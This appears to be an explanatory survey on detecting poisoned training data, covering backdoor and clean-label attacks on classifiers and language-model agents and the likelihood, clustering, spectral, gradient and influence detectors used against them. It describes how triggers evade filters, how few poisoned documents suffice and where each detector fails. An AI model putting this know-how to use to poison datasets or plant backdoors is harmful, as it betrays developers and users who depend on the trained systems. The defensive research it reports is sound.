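# Hybrid detectors for poisoned training data: combining likelihood, clustering and gradient signals

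## Poisoned training data and how detectors are judged

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. These examples are called poisoned samples. The attacker needs access only to the dataset, not to the model or the computers that train it. One defence is to remove poisoned samples from the dataset before training. A detector is a program that looks for these samples, and a hybrid detector combines more than one kind of evidence, or more than one detector, to decide whether a sample is poisoned.

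Data poisoning is older than language models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known example to 2006, when researchers used it against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Few attacks on working systems have been documented, since the attacker has to influence training. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept updating on whatever the public sent them. Most large language models don't update this way, but they learn from so much text that nobody can read it all.

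### Where poisoned samples enter

Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that conventional computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, while dataset builders often let them contribute data. An outsider can put corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send samples straight to a system that gathers them, such as a spam filter.

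Poisoned data can enter a language model's training most easily during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, most of it from the open web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined ten popular web-scale datasets and described two attacks that could guarantee that such datasets include malicious examples. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

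Developers extract and filter the text they crawl and discard most of it, so poisoned text on a web page may never reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if an attacker used public comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced those comments with poisoned text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the filters for format, language and quality. At these rates, about 0.13% of crawled documents could carry poison into the final corpus. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters they used. The estimate is based on a simulation and one developer's filters, and some sites may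 block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show.

Fine-tuning gives attackers a narrower way in. At this later stage, developers train the model on smaller sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or use tools. Much of the concern is with agents, which are models that act on a computer, and with backdoors, which are behaviours installed by poisoning that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) considers three ways to put a backdoor into an agent: poisoned fine-tuning data, a base model whose weights already contain the backdoor, and a poisoned environment from which the developer collects examples of the agent at work. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies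 of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

Poison can also arrive in the output of another model, and that text may pass on traits it never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then gave it an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats, though none of the samples mentioned them.

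### Four kinds of poisoning and their traces

The bluntest attacks, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lower a model's accuracy across the board. In an early example, the attacker sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter that learned from it began to block legitimate mail as well. These attacks are usually easy to notice because ordinary measures of performance fall, but the fall appears only after the money for training has been spent. Individual samples may reveal the attack sooner. An attacker who flips labels leaves mislabeled samples in the data, and one early method tested each sample by adding it to the training set and rejecting it if accuracy dropped. Flipping labels at random can also require changing a large percentage of the data, which gives a detector many samples to find.

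A backdoor does not change a model's overall accuracy, so testing the model on clean data does not reveal it. In BadNets (2017), which NIST counts as the first backdoor attack, the poisoned samples were images with a small patch, the trigger, added and the label changed to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier handled other images as usual but put any image with the patch into that class. The poisoned samples do, however, have labels that contradict their contents, and the same trigger recurs across them. In a language model, the counterpart of a wrong label is an answer that does not fit its prompt.

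A clean-label attack removes that contradiction. Each sample's label or answer looks correct for its input, so a person checking the data one item at a time would pass it. The remaining evidence of poisoning is often visible only through a model. In one family of image attacks that Goldblum and colleagues survey, the poisoned picture looks like an ordinary member of its class, but the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a quite different picture that the attacker wants misclassified. In another family, the sample's gradient, meaning the change in the weights that training on it would call for, points in the same direction as the change the attacker wants. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that change labels, but they assume less about what the attacker controls.

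The last kind of attack spreads a preference thinly over thousands of ordinary-looking samples. It needs no trigger or wrong answers, and perhaps no single sample could fairly be called poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built such an attack from text written by another model. Its success varied with the poisoned share of the dataset, not the number of poisoned samples.

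NIST also cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about what trace an attack leaves, and there is no reason to expect it to catch an attack that leaves a different one.

### How little poison is enough

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent measure of the threat to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Each model then went through the later training stages without poison: fine-tuning on instructions and tool use, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the finished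 agent run a script from the attacker's server.

One trigger tested was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which a user's own request might supply without the attacker's help.

| Model size | Success with the ordinary path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
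| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any one of them produced the malicious command, so the table overstates the risk of a single run. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The headline figure of about 92% applies only to the ordinary path.

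Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests, and after pretraining the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% without poison. Documents that stated the rule in plain prose reached 92.7%, while imitation transcripts of an agent obeying it reached only 3.2%. The more effective form is also harder to filter, because plain prose lacks the recognisable format of a transcript.

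In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that the success of a backdoor in their experiments depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. They pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of poisoned samples also determined success when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data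 from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not necessarily apply in every setting. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors outlast realistic later training. Hu and colleagues did, using a more complicated behaviour. At their lowest dose, about 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single 4-billion-parameter run. Graf and colleagues used poisoned comments praising one brand over another, which moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 19 percentage points after pretraining but by only 2.6 points after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect in their experiments but more in those of Hu and colleagues, perhaps because a triggered command and a general preference behave differently. If a small fixed number of poisoned samples is enough, detection becomes harder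 as datasets grow, because the samples become rarer without becoming less effective.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector assigns each sample x a score s(x), which should be higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones, and flags x when s(x) is at or above a threshold t. The score might reflect how probable the sample is under a model, how the sample groups with others in a model's internal activations, or how training on it would change the weights.

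The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Lowering t raises both or leaves them where they are, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Precision answers the question that someone looking at the flagged pile would ask, namely how much of it really is poison. If a fraction p of the dataset is poisoned, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, then

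precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

In that formula, precision falls sharply when poison is rare and p is therefore small. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 samples, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 225 of the poisoned samples and about 998 of the 99,750 clean ones, so its precision is about 18%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to roughly 69%. At the poisoning rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model, and assuming all documents were equally long, the original detector would flag about 7,000 clean documents for every poisoned one.

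A detector with low precision can still be useful. A developer with more web text than it can use may not mind discarding 1% of it, provided the discarded text is not concentrated in some dialect or subject that the model needs. The same false alarms may make the detector useless if a person has to read every flagged sample, or if the dataset is small and expensive.

Researchers often report AUROC, a single number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing scores, but it can be badly misleading about how useful they are in practice. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.95. The first scores 95% of the poisoned samples above every clean sample and the remaining 5% below them all, so it can catch 95% of the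 poison with no false alarms. The second scores every poisoned sample just below the top 5% of clean ones, so in the dataset above it would flag nearly 5,000 clean samples before it reached the first poisoned one.

Unlike these numbers, the attack success rate describes the trained model. It is how often the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted, and the only sure way to learn how a detector changes it is to remove the flagged samples, train on the rest and test. Even a detector with high recall can leave the attack success rate unchanged, because the model learns from the poisoned samples that were missed. In the worked example, 25 poisoned samples survive, which would probably have no effect, since even 100 failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. But an attacker who expects to lose nine samples in ten can plant 2,500 and be left with 250. At Graf and colleagues' rate of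 inclusion, that means trying to post on about 1.9 million pages, when about 190,000 would be enough without the detector. This makes the attack more work but hardly adds a new kind of obstacle. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters against their attack need near-perfect recall, and the worked example suggests that this is hard to reach while keeping false alarms tolerable.

There are three competing views on what to do about this. The first is that likelihood, clustering and gradient signals miss different attacks, so a detector that combines them should catch attacks that any one of them would miss. The second is that it would be better to look for one signal that tracks the effect of poison closely enough to be used alone. The third is that some poison leaves too little evidence in any one sample for screening to find, so developers should not rely on screening and should instead defend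 mainly by controlling data sources and checking the trained model and its actions.

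## What likelihood, clustering and gradient signals measure, and what each misses

Combining signals can help only if they fail on different samples. How each signal is calculated gives a good idea of where it will fail, even before testing.

It helps to keep one poisoned sample in mind: a picture of a truck labelled "deer", with a single odd-coloured pixel as the trigger.

### Likelihood scores

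A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. For a prompt x and an answer y made of T tokens, the loss is

loss(x, y) = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that gave every token a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. An image classifier's answer is a single label, and its loss is just −log p(y | x). That is about 0.01 for a label with a probability of 99% and 4.6 for a label with a probability of 1%.

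The simplest filter discards samples with high perplexity, on the assumption that poisoned text reads oddly. Many early text backdoors did, because the trigger was a rare string such as "cf" inserted into a film review. But one odd token hardly changes the average loss over a long text. If ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 and the trigger has a loss of 12, adding the trigger to a 500-token document raises its average loss by less than 0.02.

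Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, got round this by testing one word at a time. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to calculate the perplexity p₀ of a whole text and the perplexity pᵢ of the same text without word i. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

In "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" makes the sentence much more fluent, so "cf" gets a high score. The method was designed to delete suspicious words from a trained model's inputs, but it can also screen training data. On film reviews with rare-word triggers, it removed 76% of the trigger words, but 44% of the words it removed from those reviews were not triggers. It also deleted an average of about 0.6 words per clean review, most of them rare. Perplexity does not distinguish a rare word that belongs in a text from one that doesn't, which is a problem for any dataset full of names,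 dialect or technical terms.

Fluent triggers break this assumption. Qi and colleagues tested one attack that inserts a whole sentence, "I watched this 3D movie". Deleting any one word of it leaves the rest in place and may make the text less fluent. On the film reviews, ONION lowered this attack's success rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 62 points for single rare words against the same model. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) used triggers that belong in the text, such as "fever" in a medical classifier's data. A perplexity filter would also miss the plain-prose documents that worked best in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

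Afane and colleagues' own detector measures a word's effect on a classifier instead of its fluency. They train a small temporary classifier on the suspect data and measure how far its score for a class falls when they delete a word, then average that fall over all the samples of the class that contain the word. A trigger should have a large average effect even if it looks natural. An innocent word that really does predict the class may also have a large effect, and "fever" is plausibly such a word.

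### Why poison can have a high loss or a low one

A perplexity filter treats improbable samples as suspicious, but a backdoor sample can become more probable than clean ones once the model has learned the trigger. Suppose a truck picture carries the trigger and is labelled as a deer. A classifier that has never seen the poison might give it a 1% chance of being a deer, for a loss of 4.6. After learning the trigger, the classifier might give it a 99% chance, for a loss of 0.01. If a typical clean deer picture has a loss of about 0.1, the poisoned picture's loss starts above that and ends below it. At some point in between, the losses overlap and no threshold separates poisoned samples from clean ones.

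In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues measured how fast this happens. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. The average loss on the poisoned images always fell faster than the loss on the clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Their explanation is that a trigger is a shortcut, because a model needs far fewer features to recognise a fixed pattern than to recognise a deer. An attacker also wants the pattern to be easy to learn so that a small amount of poison is enough.

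Li and colleagues found that deleting the samples with the lowest loss early in training doesn't work. The loss curves are averages, and some poisoned samples still have a high loss, so deletion misses them. Several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the ones that remain may be enough. If the defender waits longer before deleting, many clean images reach a low loss too.

Their answer was to change the training so that the gap stays open. For the first 20 passes, they minimised

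sign(loss − γ) · loss, with γ = 0.5,

instead of the loss itself. When a sample's loss drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean samples near the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to fall too fast for the correction to keep up. At the end of this stage they set aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In a test with γ set to zero, few of the samples set aside were really poisoned.

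This detector has low recall by design. With 10% of the data poisoned, the 1% set aside can include at most a tenth of the poison. Li and colleagues used the isolated samples to train the model away from the backdoor, rather than relying on deletion. This cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 8%. A small, fairly pure sample of the poison can therefore be useful even if most of the poison is still in the dataset, provided the defender controls the training.

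The method assumes that the attacker's task is easier than the real one. Some clean-label attacks weaken this assumption. In feature collision, where the poisoned picture has an internal representation close to that of a different picture, the loss fell more slowly. The method also did less well against a trigger made by faintly blending a second image into the whole picture. Li and colleagues suspect this is because clean photographs contain similar patterns. Text poses a similar problem because models also learn boilerplate and repeated passages very quickly.

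### Comparing two models' likelihoods

A single likelihood score mixes up how suspicious a sample is with how difficult it is. A sentence about an obscure chemical has a high loss under almost any model. The log-likelihood ratio removes some of this by subtracting the score under a second model:

LLR(x, y) = log p_model(y | x) − log p_reference(y | x).

If the first model has trained on the suspect data and the reference hasn't, a large positive ratio means that training made the answer more probable. This alone does not show that the sample is poisoned, because training also makes clean answers more probable, and the increase can be largest for obscure facts the reference did not know. A reference trained on similar, trusted data would cancel more of this ordinary learning. But if the reference has learned from the same poisoned source, the subtraction also cancels the evidence of poisoning.

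The two likelihoods can also come from one model given two different prompts. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, did this with number sequences generated, as in the cat experiment, by a model told to love a particular animal. The original instruction made held-out sequences more probable, lowering the average loss from 0.523 with no instruction to 0.410.

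The figures describe whole datasets. A likelihood ratio can show that a dataset has a slant without showing which samples to remove, because a difference that is clear in an average can be useless for judging one sample. Suppose the ratio averages 0.1 for poisoned samples and 0 for clean ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC for single samples is about 0.53. But the average over 1,000 samples has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a fully poisoned batch of that size would stand out from a clean one.

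The defender also has to choose what to compare, since a prompt about cats won't expose a preference for a political party. Hu, Koyejo and Potts proved that, under idealised sampling, no prompt fits such a dataset better than the one that produced it. They then searched for the prompt with the lowest loss, and 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the right animal. The defender doesn't have to guess the trait to run this search, but it describes the dataset as a whole rather than scoring each sample.

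Even a sample with a high ratio may not have been written by an attacker. Logit-Linear Selection, which Hu, Koyejo and Potts also tested against, selects existing preference data that agrees with a prompted model. They used it to choose subsets of a public dataset that made models flattering or misaligned. An attacker can do this by selecting genuine samples, without altering any.

### Clustering the model's activations

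Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. The activations from a late layer are often called the sample's representation, because they hold what the network has extracted from the input before it produces its output. A backdoored classifier labels the altered truck a deer because of the odd pixel, not because of anything resembling antlers or legs. The truck's representation may therefore differ from a real deer's, even though both samples have the same label.

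Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a detector:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training sample, and separate them by label.
3. Within each label, reduce the activations to a few dimensions, because distances become less informative when there are thousands.
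4. Split each label's samples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that minimises the squared distance from samples to the centre of their cluster.
5. Decide whether the smaller cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means with k = 2 returns two clusters whether or not there are two groups. Chen and colleagues found that clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, while in poisoned classes k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in a different cluster from the clean ones. They therefore suggested treating a cluster as suspect if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly have planted. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. A third, which takes more compute, is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify those samples. If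 it classifies most of a cluster labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

Activation clustering assumes that the poison forms its own group, and that this group is smaller than the rest of the class but not too small. The lower limit can be estimated with a rough calculation. If poison makes up a share ε of a class and its centre lies a distance Δ from the centre of the clean samples, giving it its own cluster reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centre by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Splitting a bell-shaped clean group in half reduces it by about 0.64s², where s is the group's standard deviation in its widest direction. K-means favours the split with the larger reduction. When Δ is five standard deviations, the poison gets its own cluster only if it is more than about 2.6% of the class, or about 130 images out of 5,000. Below that, k-means would tend to split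 the clean samples and leave the poison mixed in with one half. A rule that always removes the smaller cluster would then discard nearly half of the class.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction in which the poison stands out, rather than a cluster. For all the samples with one label, they take the representations R(xᵢ) and subtract their mean R̄. They then use singular value decomposition to find v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most. Each sample's outlier score is its squared distance from the mean along that direction:

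τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

If the defender thinks an attacker has poisoned at most m samples, the method removes the 1.5m samples with the highest scores from each label. The defender then trains a new model on the rest.

The method failed on raw pixels because ordinary pictures vary too much. Training makes the trace visible because a trigger predicts the attacker's label so well that the network learns to amplify it. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned planes to a class of birds, the largest singular value of the representations, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613.

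They also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the share of poison in the class and Δ the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. The top direction then separates the two groups almost completely if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The smaller the share of poison, the larger the gap has to be. The guarantee needs a gap of 11σ with 5% poison, 24σ with 1%, and 77σ with 0.1%. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller gaps may work in practice. The required gap still grows as ε shrinks, because poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two groups. If that is too little to make this line the direction of greatest variance, v will point along some ordinary difference instead, such as whether the deer is in the snow.

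The score also fails when too much of the class is poisoned. The class mean lies between the two groups, εΔ from the clean centre and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned one. At 10% poison, the poisoned centre therefore scores 81 times as high as the clean one. At 50% the scores are equal, and above 50% the clean samples look like the outliers. Activation clustering also flags the clean samples above 50%, because they now form the smaller cluster. An attacker would find it difficult to poison half of a class with thousands of samples, but not necessarily half of a small one.

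Removing a fixed number of images from every class also guarantees false alarms. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. If one class contains 250 poisoned images and the defender guesses that number correctly, the method removes 1.5 times as many, or 375, from every class, for a total of 3,750. Even if it catches all 250, only 6.7% of the removed images are poisoned. The defender also seldom knows the number of poisoned images. The documentation for *art.defences.detector.poison*, an open-source module in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that includes both activation clustering and spectral signatures, gives a default expected poison share of 33% and a multiplier of 1.5. Under Tran and colleagues' rule, those defaults would remove nearly half of every class.

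Defenders also have to guess the number of directions. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried between one and 50 directions, along with other settings, on models that work with computer code. The usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one of these scenarios, the attack succeeded every time after the defence was run with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No single configuration was best throughout, and the better choices differed between low and high poisoning rates, which defenders don't know in advance.

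### Whitening the clean variation

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, tackled the case in which ordinary variation hides the poison. They first reduce the representations to k dimensions. They then estimate the mean μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples with robust statistics, meaning estimators that a minority of bad samples can't pull far off. Next they rescale every reduced representation h as

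h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).

This step, called whitening, gives the clean samples about the same variance in every direction, so that large natural variation in one direction no longer hides a shift caused by poison in another. The final score combines a sample's distance along the top direction with its overall distance from the centre. In a test with one trigger, filtering by the top direction alone left 118 poisoned samples in the data, while filtering by the combined score left none.

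Whitening helped most when there were too few poisoned images for the original spectral method to detect. Hayase and colleagues found that, against a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the original method worked with 512 or more poisoned images but failed with 64 to 256. In that range it removed clean images instead, which raised the poisoned share and made the attack slightly more successful. The original method also missed most of the poison when the poisoned samples used two different triggers, because the poison's trace was spread over more than one direction.

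SPECTRE still needs an estimate of how much poison there is. It also needs enough clean samples to estimate their covariance, so the choice of k, the number of dimensions, matters a lot. If k is too small, the method may lose the direction that reveals the poison, but 5,000 images are not enough to estimate the covariance reliably when k is too large. Hayase and colleagues show a case in which the method failed completely with 60 dimensions.

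### When the poison does not separate

Rescaling can't reveal a difference that is absent from the representations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean representations don't separate well enough for activation clustering. Tran and colleagues, however, removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset. These results can both hold if the trigger shifts the representations too little to form a separate cluster but enough to change the direction of greatest variance. They suggest that separability depends on the combination of trigger, trained model, amount of poison and detection method.

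Attackers can also try to make poisoned and clean representations overlap. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten image backdoors, two of them designed to keep these representations close together. Those two did leave small traces in the representations, but they were less reliable as attacks. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, one of them succeeded 92% of the time on CIFAR-10 and less than 3% of the time on each of the three other datasets. Blending in may weaken the backdoor, because the network has to treat a triggered input differently at some stage to give a different answer. However, that difference need not appear in the layer the defender examines.

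Text adds a further difficulty because open-ended answers have no class labels. The defender has to decide which samples to compare, and in a poor grouping, differences of subject or style can hide the poison. The model that supplies the representations also matters. Draganov and colleagues tested these methods on representations from a general-purpose sentence encoder, not from the model that would learn from the data. Such an encoder can place texts on similar subjects near each other, but it has had no training that would amplify the attacker's signal. Their main datasets also consisted entirely of poisoned samples, so there was no clean majority from which outliers could differ.

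### Per-sample gradients

Training changes a model's weights in small steps that lower the loss. If θ stands for all the weights, the per-sample gradient is

g(x, y) = ∇θ loss(x, y).

A sample's gradient, g, lists the rate at which the loss on that sample would rise as each weight increased. A training step on this sample alone would change the weights from θ to θ − ηg, where η is a small step size. The gradient's norm (its length) measures how strongly the sample would change the model, and its direction shows which weights would change and which way.

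The last layer of a classifier shows how this relates to the other two signals. Let h be the representation that enters the layer, p the list of probabilities that comes out, and e a list with 1 at the sample's given label and 0 everywhere else. The gradient for that layer's weights is

G = (p − e)hᵀ, and its norm is ‖p − e‖ · ‖h‖.

The gradient for the model's last layer is the product of two factors. The first measures how wrong the model's prediction is, as the loss does, and the second is the representation that clustering uses. Last-layer gradients therefore partly overlap with the other two signals, and a detector that combines all three may count some of the same evidence twice. Gradients from earlier layers add more new information.

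The norm therefore has the same problem as the loss. When the model gives "deer" a 1% probability for the truck picture, the first factor is about 1. When that probability reaches 99%, the factor is about 0.01, so the norm is roughly a hundred times smaller if h has a similar length. A filter for large gradients could catch the picture early in training and miss it at the end.

A gradient's direction can reveal poisoned samples that clustering activations misses. Suppose the truck's representation is so close to a real deer's that their activations don't separate. Before the model has learned the trigger, the truck's error is still different, because the model puts too much probability on "truck" and too little on "deer". The gradient combines the error with the representation, so it can separate the two. Poisoned samples also have similar gradients if the same trigger and the same wrong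 answer require the same change to the weights. Some detectors cluster gradients for this reason, and *GradSentry* (2026) takes them only at a language model's output projection layer, which corresponds to the last layer described here.

Clean-label poisons have correct labels, so their gradients lack the labelling error that could reveal them. The defender may then have to recognise the attacker's goal from the gradient's direction, but gradients from ordinary samples also point in many directions. A preference spread thinly over many samples is even harder to detect. One sample in Draganov and colleagues' pro-British dataset asks for 15 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". The gradient of such a sample can be treated as a large part that concerns the question plus a tiny part δu that favours Britain, where u is a direction shared by all the samples. Over n samples, the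 tiny parts add up to nδu. If the large parts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum grows only in proportion to √n. With enough samples, the preference can therefore shape the model even though it is a negligible part of any one gradient.

### Influence on a chosen behaviour

A defender who knows what the poison does can ask a narrower question of each gradient. Let f(θ) be a number that measures some behaviour, such as the log-probability that an agent runs a particular command. After one small training step on a sample, f changes by approximately

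−η ∇f(θ) · g(x, y).

Samples that push f upwards are suspects. An influence function refines this to estimate how the fully trained model would change:

influence(x, y) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x, y),

where H, called the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, this approximates the effect of giving one sample very slightly more weight in training, without the expense of training the model again. Chen and colleagues dismissed the older approach, retraining to test each sample, as infeasible for deep networks.

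Of these signals, influence comes closest to measuring what the defender cares about, but it depends on choosing the right f. Performance on clean test data, the obvious choice, gives no direct sign of a backdoor, and Chen and colleagues point out that the defender has no inputs containing the trigger. For an agent backdoor, the defender would need to guess both the trigger and the command. Both may be known once someone has seen the deployed agent misbehave. Influence is then a good way to trace the training samples responsible, but it is too late to screen them out before deployment.

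Poison that affects ordinary inputs is easier to test for. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives the example of poison that teaches a model to write negative summaries of positive documents. Its method averages each training sample's influence over 1,000 clean validation documents and flags the highest-scoring samples as candidates for removal. Before this screening, the defender has to fine-tune the summarisation model on the suspect data, which may poison it. Activation clustering and spectral signatures also require training a model on the suspect data first.

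Influence scores can also be low because the attacker planted more poison than necessary. If 250 documents are enough to install a backdoor and the dataset contains 500, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the 500 together cause the backdoor. Estimating the influence of a whole group could avoid this, but only if the defender already has some idea of which samples belong to the group.

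Gradient signals also require a lot of storage and computation. For a model with 7 billion weights, each per-sample gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the 52,000 samples in Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Draganov and colleagues used, would take about 730 terabytes. The full Hessian would have 7 billion rows and as many columns. Researchers therefore use gradients from a few layers, compress them, or approximate the Hessian. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* reports that one such approximation took under an hour on a single graphics processor for summarisation models with 400 million weights. The pretraining corpora discussed earlier involve larger models and far more samples, and any shortcut that makes the calculation feasible may also discard the part of the gradient that contains the poison's trace.

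The blind spots of the main signals follow from the assumptions behind them:

| Signal | Assumption about the poison | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| High perplexity, including ONION | The trigger or text reads oddly | Fluent sentences and triggers that suit their context |
| High loss under a trusted model | The answer doesn't fit the input | Clean-label attacks |
| Low loss early in training | The trigger is easier to learn than the real task | Slowly learned poison; clean samples that are just as easy |
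| Log-likelihood ratio | The poison is more probable under one model or prompt than another | The wrong comparison; poison in both models; differences too small to show in one sample |
| Activation clustering | The poison forms a separate minority within its class | Very rare poison; half a class or more; overlapping activations |
| Spectral signatures | The poison lies along the direction of greatest variance | The same cases, and poison hidden in a low-variance direction or split between triggers |
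| SPECTRE | The poison stands out once clean variation is equal in all directions | No shift in the representations; too few clean samples to estimate their variation |
| Gradient norm | The poison calls for unusually large changes to the weights | Poison the model has already learned; small changes spread over many samples |
| Gradient direction | Poisoned samples call for the same distinctive change | Clean-label attacks whose gradients resemble ordinary ones; thinly spread preferences |
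| Influence | The defender can measure the behaviour that the poison causes | Unknown triggers or goals; more poison than the attack needs |

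## The case for combining detectors, and the rules for doing it

The case for combining detectors starts from strong arguments that every detector must assume something about poison. If those arguments are right, we can't avoid the blind spots described above by building a detector that assumes nothing.

### Why a detector has to assume something

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, like fur or wheels. To show this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to another picture made the model more likely to predict "cat". The altered training pictures were still labelled correctly, since each one did show a cat.

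An attacker may not need to alter the data. Pasting a tennis ball into a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet classify the picture as a tennis ball, and pasting in antlers can similarly make a model trained on CIFAR-10 classify a picture as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of injected backdoor in unpoisoned models. A detector that looks only at the data has no grounds for flagging an injected trigger but not a natural one such as antlers, because the dataset does not record how either got there.

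Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this claim in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They considered a detector that sees the whole training set, knows the exact distribution of clean data, and only has to decide whether the set contains poison. If the number of possible samples is infinite, every such detector does no better than chance against some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, the training set needed to guarantee any improvement on chance grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible samples. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32-by-32 colour images, so by their formula a guarantee for images of that size would need more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ training samples.

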